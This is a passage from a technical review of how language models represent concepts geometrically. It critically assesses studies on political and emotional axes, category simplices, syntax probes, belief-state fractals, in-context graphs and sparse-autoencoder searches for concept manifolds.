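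The best evidence for more than one political dimension comes from models' answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave seven models personas for all four corners of a map of economic and social views. Six of the seven came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, by 3 to 11 percentage points. The two axes therefore seem to be linked, though the models could move on both. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also places models on a two-axis map, but derives it from the votes and known positions of real parties. Its two dimensions come from political science, and neither study examines activations.

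Legislators would suit a test of curvature because political scientists have long used voting records to place them on a continuous scale. One could average a model's activations over tweets by legislators with similar scores, then compare how well a line, a curve and separate party clusters fit held-out legislators. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts a curve if words from nearby positions on the scale occur together more often than words from distant ones. One component would then separate moderates from legislators at both extremes, but a difference in tone between the two groups' tweets could produce the same pattern.

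### Abstract concepts or familiar scales

The emotion studies show that an abstract concept can occupy several dimensions, but they provide little evidence of curvature. Claude and Gemma have a fairly straight valence axis and a less stable arousal axis, along with many dimensions that neither scale explains. Choi and Weber's parabola is the only curve the researchers tested, and two straight axes can explain it. The circle in Yamauchi and Aizawa's embeddings came from the training objective. The work on political leaning supports one or more straight directions.

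The choice of concepts also limits how far these results generalize to other abstract concepts. Researchers compared emotions with valence and arousal because psychologists had already collected the ratings, and political studies started from parties, ideological labels or existing two-axis tests. One 2026 search found a group of features for political bias without starting from a list of concepts, but finding the group does not by itself show its shape.

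Bigelow and colleagues' story genres, such as adventure and tragedy, are a partial exception because they have no standard coordinates. Distances between genres in the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with those in its activations, almost as high as for emotions. This suggests that concepts without published scales can also have structured geometry. However, the genres also ran from positive to negative, so a familiar continuous scale may still account for much of the structure.

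## 2024 to 2026: categories, syntax and beliefs about hidden states

Researchers have described geometric shapes in how language models represent categories such as mammals, birds and fish, even though these have no natural order that would suggest a line or a circle. They have also described shapes for grammar, hidden states and networks of arbitrary links. These cases could extend the list of multidimensional representations beyond continuous and ordered variables, but most of them have an underlying graded quantity.

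| Concept | Claimed shape | Graded quantity underneath | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Polytope with one corner per category | None, unless some categories are more alike than others | Pretrained language models |
| Kinds within kinds | Perpendicular subspaces, or a lattice | Distance on the tree of kinds | Pretrained language models |
| Grammatical links | Distances and angles between words | Number of links between two words | Pretrained language models |
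| Hidden states | Fractal inside a triangle | Probability of each state | Small transformers trained on artificial data |
| Graphs learned from a prompt | Grid or ring | Number of steps between two words | Pretrained language models given artificial prompts |

### Categories as corners

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked which vector represents a property such as "is an animal". They worked at the model's output, where every token *y* in the vocabulary has a vector g(*y*). The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of g(*y*) with the final activation. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by

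ℓ · (g(*y*₁) − g(*y*₀)).

A vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat". It must therefore have the same inner product with every animal word, and in the theory, its inner product with all other words is zero. A set of categories forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the category vectors at its corners. If the model can adjust each category's probability freely, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

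The theory predicts that a category's vector is perpendicular to the differences between its subcategories' vectors. For example, making animals more likely should not change the odds between mammals and birds, so the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal".

The researchers tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into kinds. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words in Gemma-2B. On average, the remaining words had close to the predicted value along that vector, and random words were close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the remaining words were close to zero too. This is good evidence that members of a category share a direction in the model's output vocabulary. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were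 similar.

### Why a simplex proves little

The simplex itself is much weaker evidence. Any *k* points form a simplex of *k* − 1 dimensions unless three of them lie on a line, four lie in a plane, and so on. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and four random points there will practically never lie in a plane. A set of points needs explaining when it takes up fewer than *k* − 1 dimensions. Haiku's 150 character counts, for example, could have formed a simplex of 149 dimensions, but they take up only about six.

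Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* by running the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated words. They again found a simplex and right angles. Random output vectors from an untrained model gave the same shapes. The vectors for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

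Part of the reason is whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. If the space had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening could make all token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, *a* to *f*. The first three are called "bleggs", and *a* and *b* are different kinds of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the vector for "blegg" is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. Its inner product with *a* − *b* is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theory of hierarchies predicts, even though the categories are meaningless.

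Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with cosine similarities typically within about 0.02 of zero. Park, Choe and colleagues found that the right angles disappear without whitening.

The original paper had already tested for some of these effects. Even with shuffled vectors, a parent category's vector was perpendicular to the step from parent to child. This happens because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose the parent vector *p* is the average of N perpendicular vectors, each with squared length *d*, and the child vector *c* is the average of some of them. Then *c* · *p* and *p* · *p* both equal *d*/N, so *p* · (*c* − *p*) = 0.

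To remove this effect, the researchers drew a separate 70 percent sample of words for each category. The cosine similarity stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They took this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning, but sampling alone can produce the drop. If a child has half of its parent's words, the expected cosine similarity for shuffled vectors is −0.24. In a real category the words resemble one another, so different samples have similar averages and the drop largely disappears. The control mainly confirms that words in a category are alike.

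The paper's intervention adds little to this. Adding a plant-to-animal direction changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But these numbers follow directly from applying the log-odds formula to the words used to define the directions. The intervention does not test what the model does with the direction in its earlier layers.

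### Trees as stretched simplices

The distances between categories are more informative than the right angles. Park, Choe and colleagues found that categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, had similar vectors, and that this similarity vanished when they shuffled the vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation, which Karkada and colleagues' work on months and places had lacked. Words that are close in the category hierarchy tend to appear together in text, which gives their vectors a pattern the paper calls hierarchical splitting. The first principal components separate large branches, and later ones separate smaller branches within them.

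For example, a tree might contain two mammals and two birds, where each animal has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other animal in its class and 0.1 with the two in the other class. The similarity matrix has three eigenvectors besides the constant one. One separates the mammals from the birds and has eigenvalue 1.3. The other two separate the animals within each class and have eigenvalue 0.5. The four points still form a tetrahedron, but it is stretched, with 57 percent of the variance along the line between the classes.

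The paper finds this pattern in word2vec embeddings of symmetric parts of WordNet and in the representations of large language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions. The tetrahedron would be regular if all categories were equally similar, and training could also favour that layout. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work on neural collapse, in which networks trained to classify inputs move their categories towards the corners of a simplex.

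A hierarchy of discrete categories can therefore have a graded structure, because the distance between two categories on the tree can take several values. One of Modell's examples, the evolutionary descent of species, comes from a model trained on genomes rather than text.

### A lattice of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines categories by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if it lies beyond the threshold in that direction. A concept is the region where several such conditions hold. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific common generalisation (their join) and a most general common specialisation (their meet).

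Xiong took animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, and had GPT-4o choose attributes and decide which objects had them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Each range covers results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

| Task | Physical domains | Abstract domains | Random baseline, all domains |
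|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects have which attributes | 78–83 | 70–75 | 45–50 |
| Which concepts are kinds of others | 57–77 | 61–70 | 33–51 |

The attribute scores support the assumption that many attributes have approximately linear boundaries, at least as GPT-4o labels them. The lattice adds no further evidence, because every table of objects and attributes produces one. Xiong's proof uses the model's geometry only to fill in a table of yes-or-no answers, and the lattice then follows from a standard result. Random directions would also produce a lattice, though probably a meaningless one.

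A better test is whether operations on the lattice give sensible results. The join of "dog" and "wolf" returned "predator" and "canine", which are plausible generalisations. The meet of "eagle" and "falcon" should contain only birds that are both, but it returned "eagle", "falcon", "hawk" and "osprey", which look more like neighbours of the two words than their intersection. In quantitative tests, the method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than an average of the two words' vectors did, so it captures some of the hierarchy. But it builds its regions from single directions and flat boundaries, so it is not a new example of a curved representation.

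### Grammar as distance and angle

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "the cat chases the mouse", "cat" is the subject of "chases" and "mouse" is its object. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced a structural probe, which learns a linear map B so that

‖B(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

matches the number of links between words *i* and *j*, where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are their activations. Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. If every link in the tree has its own perpendicular direction and length 1, then by Pythagoras a path of three links has squared length 3.

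The structural probe ignores the type of each syntactic link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced a polar probe that uses distance to encode whether two words are linked and angle to encode the type of link. In addition to the structural probe's objective, it learns to make links of the same type point in the same direction and links of different types perpendicular.

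The polar probe was trained on about 12,000 English sentences with hand-labelled trees. In layer 16 of the models, the similarity between links distinguished pairs of the same type from pairs of different types with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe. A polar probe on an untrained model stayed at chance. The polar probe got the connection, direction and type all correct for 63 percent of links in Llama-2-7b, 61 percent in Mistral-7B and 70 percent in BERT-large. In Llama, it performed best with 128 dimensions.

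The result for the untrained model shows that the probe cannot impose this geometry on arbitrary activations. But raw activations already scored 0.80 without any probe. The researchers suggest this is because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters. A step from a noun to its article then differs from a step between a noun and a verb, even if the model does not represent the sentence's structure. Comparing "the cat chases the mouse" with "the mouse chases the cat" would be a harder test, because the words are identical and only their roles change.

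The two objectives also conflict. In "the big red car", both adjectives have the same type of link to "car". If these links have the same length and direction, "big" and "red" must lie at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. A model could not satisfy both objectives exactly, so the polar system can only be an approximation.

The probe was also trained to produce certain distances and angles, so its results are weak evidence that the model organises grammar this way by itself. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the geometry. If the account is right, the model represents syntax in many dimensions, with syntactic links as vectors rather than parts of a curve.

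### Probabilities in a fractal

The theory of belief states predicts the detailed shape of a model's representations before anyone examines the model. It starts from a hidden Markov process, which moves randomly between hidden states, emitting tokens as it moves. An observer sees only the tokens, so it can at best track the probability of each state.

Suppose a process has two states. State 1 emits A 80 percent of the time and B otherwise, while state 2 does the reverse. After each token, the process stays in the same state 90 percent of the time. An observer who gives state 1 a 50 percent chance and then sees an A should raise that chance to 74 percent for the next token. A second A would raise it to 84 percent, while a B would lower it to 43 percent. The observer's belief is a continuous quantity even though the process has only two states.

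In general, if the row vector η contains the current probabilities and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of emitting token *x* during each move between states, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With three states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs about the hidden state to a smaller, distorted copy within it, and repeating this produces a fractal. A linear regression from the model's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs recovered the fractal. When the researchers fitted the regression to only 20 percent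 of the inputs, the fractal also appeared on the other 80 percent. After they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

These controls provide much stronger evidence than finding a simplex among category vectors. The triangle is only the space of possible probabilities, so the evidence comes from where thousands of inputs fall inside it. However, in this process the beliefs closely match the next-token probabilities, which the model has to predict anyway.

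A second process helps distinguish representations of beliefs about the hidden state from representations of next-token predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This structure appeared only in the combined activations from all layers.

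The model therefore keeps information it will need later. The study does not show that the model uses this representation to update its beliefs, because the researchers did not intervene on the representation. A linear layout is also not necessary for the task, since a hand-built transformer predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Choosing a flat representation

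A belief over *k* hidden states takes *k* − 1 dimensions, so a belief over the hidden states behind natural language would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has. One solution is to track independent parts of the world separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compared this with tracking all combinations of their states together.

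If two independent yes-or-no facts have probabilities *p* and *q*, their four combinations have probabilities *pq*, *p*(1 − *q*), (1 − *p*)*q* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). As *p* and *q* vary, these trace a saddle-shaped surface in three dimensions. The model can use this curved representation, or it can store *p* and *q* along two perpendicular directions, which holds the same information in a flat square and uses one fewer dimension.

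The experiment used five independent processes, each of which needs two dimensions. A joint representation of all five would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate representations would need only 10 in total. The researchers combined the outputs of the five processes into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the input did not reveal that there were five parts. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance, compared with the 135 that the joint representation would have needed. Each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Wider models, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

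The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so representing each process separately lost information. With 20 percent noise, the model's representation stayed close to the separate layout. With more noise, the model first compressed its activations to about 10 dimensions and only later expanded them to improve its predictions.

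These are the clearest results on what determines a representation's dimensions, because the researchers knew exactly how the data was generated. But all the models were small transformers or recurrent networks trained on artificial sequences. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues consider it plausible that large language models do the same, but did not test any.

### Graphs learned from a prompt

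A pretrained model can also pick up an arbitrary structure from its prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, a sequence in which each word is a grid neighbor of the previous one. With enough text, the model assigned most of its probability to valid next words. A PCA plot of the average activation for each word then looked like the grid. Rings and hexagonal networks gave similar results.

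When the words were weekdays in a scrambled ring, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. The researchers proposed that the model reorganises its representations to reduce

E = Σ ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖²,

where *hᵢ* is the average activation for word *i* and the sum runs over linked pairs. They proved that if a non-trivial set of vectors minimises E, its first two principal components draw the graph. In Llama, E reached its lowest value shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which they took as a sign that the model learns the structure before using it.

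*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Previous-token heads copy information from each word to the next, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. Repeating an earlier continuation always gives a valid step. The copying also mixes each word's activation with those of its neighbours, so neighbouring words come to have similar average activations.

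The post tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama on the grid task.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Preserved |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |

The grid remained when accuracy collapsed, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The post also reports that taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, just once, produced a clear grid in a PCA plot.

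A ring of eight words shows why. The mixing step multiplies a wave with *k* cycles by 1 + cos(π*k*/4), the same factors as in the eight-point example that explained Haiku's ripples. This multiplies each wave's variance by the square of its factor, so the one-cycle waves account for about 73 percent of the variance between words, and PCA shows a ring. The model doesn't need to search for the graph's structure to produce this ring. Individual activations also fit this account, as those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

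The explanation is incomplete because previous-token heads work from the start of the text but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. The post's tests also covered only the grid. Park, Lee and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which changing activations along the main components affected the model's predictions, so the components may still play some role.

Later findings differ on how much models can do with these representations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models a random walk and found that they struggled with the tasks that followed, such as working out a rule that links words at one position to words at another.

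Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) used walks that mixed two competing graphs, and found that the model represented them in perpendicular subspaces. Replacing activations in late layers transferred the preference for one graph almost completely. Steering towards one graph also worked, but not when the researchers shuffled the labels or used other vectors of the same length. They conclude that models both infer the graph and copy earlier steps. The interventions are good evidence that the model uses information about which graph applies. The two subspaces are weaker evidence, since mixing words with neighbours from both graphs might also produce them.

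The choice of graphs limits the evidence this provides about unordered concepts. The words have no order of their own, but a ring or grid gives them positions, which the resulting plots show. If every word were linked to every other, neighbour mixing would leave them equally far apart, in a simplex. A tree would be more informative, as it has graded distances but no natural layout on a line, ring or grid.

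## 2026: searching without a list of concepts

Researchers found most of the known curves by picking a concept, collecting its values and plotting them. This method can't show how common curves are. Engels and colleagues' 2024 search started from SAE features instead, but it grouped them by the similarity of their directions, and the only clear examples it found were calendar concepts. In April 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by researchers at Goodfire and several universities, proposed grouping features by when they are active. The paper also explains how SAEs break a curve into pieces, which any search through SAE features has to put back together.

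### Capture, shattering and dilution

Like Modell and colleagues, the paper treats an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, out of many possible ones. An SAE captures a manifold of ambient dimension *k* if a fixed group of at most *k* features can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error. For a circle, *k* is two.

An SAE with more features may instead tile the manifold in one of two ways. In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the manifold and overlaps little with neighboring features. In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point, and no group of *k* features accounts for the whole manifold.

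| Regime | Size of the group | Features active at one point | Tendency within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most *k* | The same ones everywhere | Active together |
| Shattering | Much larger than *k* | One or very few | Mutually exclusive |
| Dilution | Much larger than *k* | Several, changing gradually | Mixed |

The paper proves that capture occurs under strict conditions. Some group of *k* features must span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction must be accurate, and every pair of features in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A single pair above the limit, anywhere in the dictionary, breaks the condition. The proof also replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an ideal procedure for choosing features. The result therefore describes a best case that a large SAE is unlikely to reach.

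Another, simpler obstacle is that SAE features can't have negative strengths, so two features at right angles reach only the quarter of the plane between them. A constant offset can make up for this with a single circle, but not with dozens of shapes that are each present for some inputs and absent for others. A circle around the origin then needs at least three features, one more than its ambient dimension. Cones like the one Engels and colleagues found for weekdays avoid this problem, because three features can enclose a cone in three dimensions.

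### A test with known shapes

To find out when each regime arises, the researchers built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 manifolds. These were six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four of the manifolds. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 features on two million activations, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at a time.

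They then picked features for each shape one at a time, each time taking the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the first few reconstructed the shape. Capture was best with about four active features. With fewer, individual features were shared by several unrelated shapes. Dilution began when more were active.

This optimum is surprisingly low. The shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four of them at once should take 10 or 11 active features. The patterns of joint activity that the search relies on were clearest with 8 to 16. The test is also easier than searching a real language model. The 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total, so they could just fit into 128 without sharing any, although random placement makes them overlap. The concepts in a language model presumably need far more dimensions than the model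 has.

### Nine concepts in Llama

For the test on a real model, the researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. The researchers chose nine concepts in advance.

| Concept | Text given to the model | Paper's label for the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A sentence giving the degrees Fahrenheit outside | Line |
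| Age | A sentence giving someone's age in years | Line |
| Formality | Texts from an earlier study of formality | Line |
| Sentence length | Wikipedia text | Line |
| Political bias | Texts expanded with GPT-5 | One-dimensional, continuous |
| Weekday | Times and days | Circle |
| Year | Dates | Helix |
| Colour | Hex codes | Paraboloid |
| Location | Coordinates, followed by a prompt for the country | Hierarchical tree |

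"Line" seems to mean a range with two ends rather than a straight path, because the paper describes the plots as curved. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, explained variance kept rising as the researchers added features, and levelled off only well beyond the ambient dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. The average is good evidence that SAEs don't generally capture concepts compactly, but it can't show whether they did so for some of the nine concepts, such as any that vary along a nearly straight path.

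The features for years also show that a single feature in a tiling can cover several separate stretches. Most SAEs had some features for the final digit, which respond to every tenth year, and others for the decade. Together, a final-digit feature and a decade feature identify a year. Tokenization probably contributes to this, since Llama 3 splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7".

Temperature and age raise a similar problem because both prompts state the value as a number, so the curves may partly be Llama's representation of whole numbers rather than of heat or age. When the researchers moved activations along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. Moving them along the age curve had the same effect on words from "young" to "elderly". This shows that Llama can use the region to choose a suitable word. To separate the concept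 from the number, one could plot 72 degrees, 72 years and bus number 72 together and see which points coincide.

### Grouping features by their activity

The search looks for features that depend on one another, whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. It ignores the strength of each feature and records only whether feature *i* is on (s*ᵢ* = 1) or off (s*ᵢ* = −1) for each token. It then fits the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

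p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ* + Σ h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number h*ᵢ* accounts for how often a feature is on, so a feature that is nearly always active does not seem related to everything. The coupling J*ᵢⱼ* is positive if two features favour being on together and negative if they exclude each other.

Couplings also leave out indirect relations. Suppose that in an Ising model, features 1 and 2 have a coupling of 1, as do features 2 and 3, while features 1 and 3 have none. If each feature is on half the time, the correlation between features 1 and 2 is tanh(1), or 0.76. Features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.58, but only because both are coupled to feature 2. A search based on correlations would wrongly treat this as a direct link.

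This works only for influences that pass through other recorded features. If a text's topic activates several features but no feature represents the topic itself, those features will still be coupled to one another.

An algorithm then groups features that are strongly coupled, whether the coupling is positive or negative. It can therefore find both shattered manifolds, whose features exclude each other, and captured ones, whose features are active together. A final check keeps only the groups whose activity varies mainly along a few principal components.

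Cosine similarity can miss both kinds of group. Two features that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and even neighbouring features on a shattered curve can be too far apart to be linked. If five features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31. The 2024 search of Mistral 7B cut all links between features with a similarity below 0.5, so it would have split such a circle into five separate features.

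The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine SAE features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts best, so the test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure. Cosine similarity failed to separate the concepts, but the comparison probably put it at a disadvantage. If the researchers picked the nine features with the step-by-step procedure from the artificial test, each new feature had to explain variance that the previous ones had missed, which favours features with different directions.

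### One new group

The researchers ran the search on one SAE with 32,768 features. The search recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had started with. It also found a group they had not looked for, which responds to the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They call this concept epistemic uncertainty.

This is an advance because nobody had proposed the concept beforehand. But the paper does not report how many groups the search returned, how many the researchers examined or how many they could not interpret, so readers cannot tell whether this was one new find among ten groups or among a thousand. The paper also reports no intervention on the new group, so it is unclear whether Llama uses these features together.

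The Ising search allows unordered categories, which Engels and colleagues' definition rules out in advance. Features for different dog breeds would rarely be active on the same token, so the search could group them by mutual exclusion. However, the final check favours small sets, because 30 equally distant categories vary equally along 29 components and would not look low-dimensional.

The paper nevertheless describes manifolds as "ubiquitous" in language models. Its evidence comes from nine domains that the researchers chose because their values can vary continuously. None is a plain set of unordered categories. Location is the only one they label a hierarchy, and even there the prompts contain continuous coordinates. The new find also varies by degree, so it can't show whether curves are more common among graded concepts or just easier to recognise there. The researchers are more cautious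 about the word "manifold" itself, which they call "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### Rebuilding the shapes from single directions

Peng and colleagues, who rebuilt the colour manifold from eight one-dimensional SAE features, call the features in their theory atomic. Each has one direction and a strength of zero or more, and at most K are active on any input. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They also prove that as SAEs get larger, they should recover more of these atomic features, starting with the most common.

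Features from small SAEs should therefore reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.

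This is weaker evidence against tiling than it seems, because the test would miss changes in how features tile a circle. A larger SAE could keep changing the features by cutting each curve into finer pieces, but the test counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows them to be about 45 degrees apart. With four or more features spaced evenly around a circle, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so two different tilings of the same circle could match almost perfectly.

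The recovery theorem also assumes that active features can take any combination of strengths. This assumption fails on a tiled curve, where the feature for January has to weaken as the one for February strengthens. The theorem therefore does not cover the cases in dispute.

Peng and colleagues' second example is the calendar. They ran PCA on the strengths of 12 month-related features across 366 dates without years, and recovered the shape the dates form in the full embeddings. As with the colours, the shape depends on overlap between neighbouring features. The theory allows for this overlap but does not predict it. Karkada and colleagues' work on co-occurrence offers a possible explanation. The two sides disagree about whether later layers read 12 separate strengths or one position on a curve, and a plot of activations can't show which is right.

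The atomic theory poses a more direct problem for searches based on cosine similarity. Peng and colleagues argue that SAE features often have similar directions because a dictionary that is too small, or allows too few active features, mixes a shared parent feature into each of them. Among the features they selected for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 with 32,768 features to 0.01 with 131,072, but the larger SAE also allowed twice as many active features. A search might therefore find a group of features in one SAE but not in a larger one.

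### Unstable features

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that manifolds could explain this, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces. In its experiments, the directions of different SAEs matched poorly overall, but the SAEs agreed closely on the layout of points from a given manifold. This agreement is weak evidence, since all the SAEs had to reconstruct the same activations, and accurate reconstruction preserves their layout.

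Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested the idea in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The unstable features lay mostly in a subspace that was similar across SAEs. In a simulation where 20 features shared a plane, SAEs found the plane each time but divided it up differently.

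The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but the subspace in GPT-2 is far too large to represent one concept, with an effective dimension about 60 percent of the residual stream's. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of the variance of unrelated directions, so some agreement between SAEs is unavoidable. The unstable features also do not look like pieces of curves for dates or temperatures. Their automatic descriptions mention word fragments 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

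Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with many similar neighbours were more stable in Pythia-70m, a small model. They had expected these features to be the least stable, because a shared subspace leaves room for rotation. Across tokens, the activations of matching features from different SAEs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE had a median correlation of at most 0.03. Overlapping tiles would be active on many of the same tokens, so most of these neighbours are probably not overlapping tiles, though they could still be separate pieces of a shattered curve.

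Some instability comes from training on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on up to 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matching features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million, even though reconstruction was already good with 5 million. More data does not remove all the instability, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent.

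These results make instability a poor guide to where curves are. The Ising search used a single SAE, so the results also suggest training a second one from another starting point to check whether the group for scientific uncertainty reappears. An interpretable group is not enough evidence by itself, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained plausible descriptions even for SAE features from a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Those features rarely reappeared when the SAEs were trained from a different starting point.

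### When curves use up the dictionary

Tiling could also hide rare concepts from a search. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated SAE training as a decision about how many features to spend on each concept. They assumed that the *i*th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and that spending *n* features on a concept reduces its loss in proportion to *n* to the power −β. When β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that an SAE with N features finds grows only in proportion to

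N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE ten times larger finds only five times as many concepts and uses its other features to divide common curves more finely. In one simulation with a single manifold among otherwise simple concepts, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in strength, as real concepts do, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the problem. The result is hard to reconcile with the dilution in Llama, but each of their SAEs had only one shape to represent, while Llama's have to share features among thousands of concepts. Michaud and colleagues also found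 few nearly identical directions in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which is evidence against very fine tiling but not against tiling with coarser pieces.

### Blocks instead of single features

A different kind of dictionary could avoid the need to reassemble curves afterwards. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks of several directions. Their block-sparse featurizers aim to minimise

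½‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (number of active blocks),

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is its reconstruction and λ sets the price of each block. An ordinary SAE pays for every active feature, which is why it tiles circles. A block costs the same wherever the point lies on the circle, so tiling brings no saving.

On artificial data made by summing manifolds, three versions of the method reconstructed each shape with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary SAE. The method assumes that data has this structure, so the result confirms that it works when the assumption is true but doesn't show that the assumption holds for language models.

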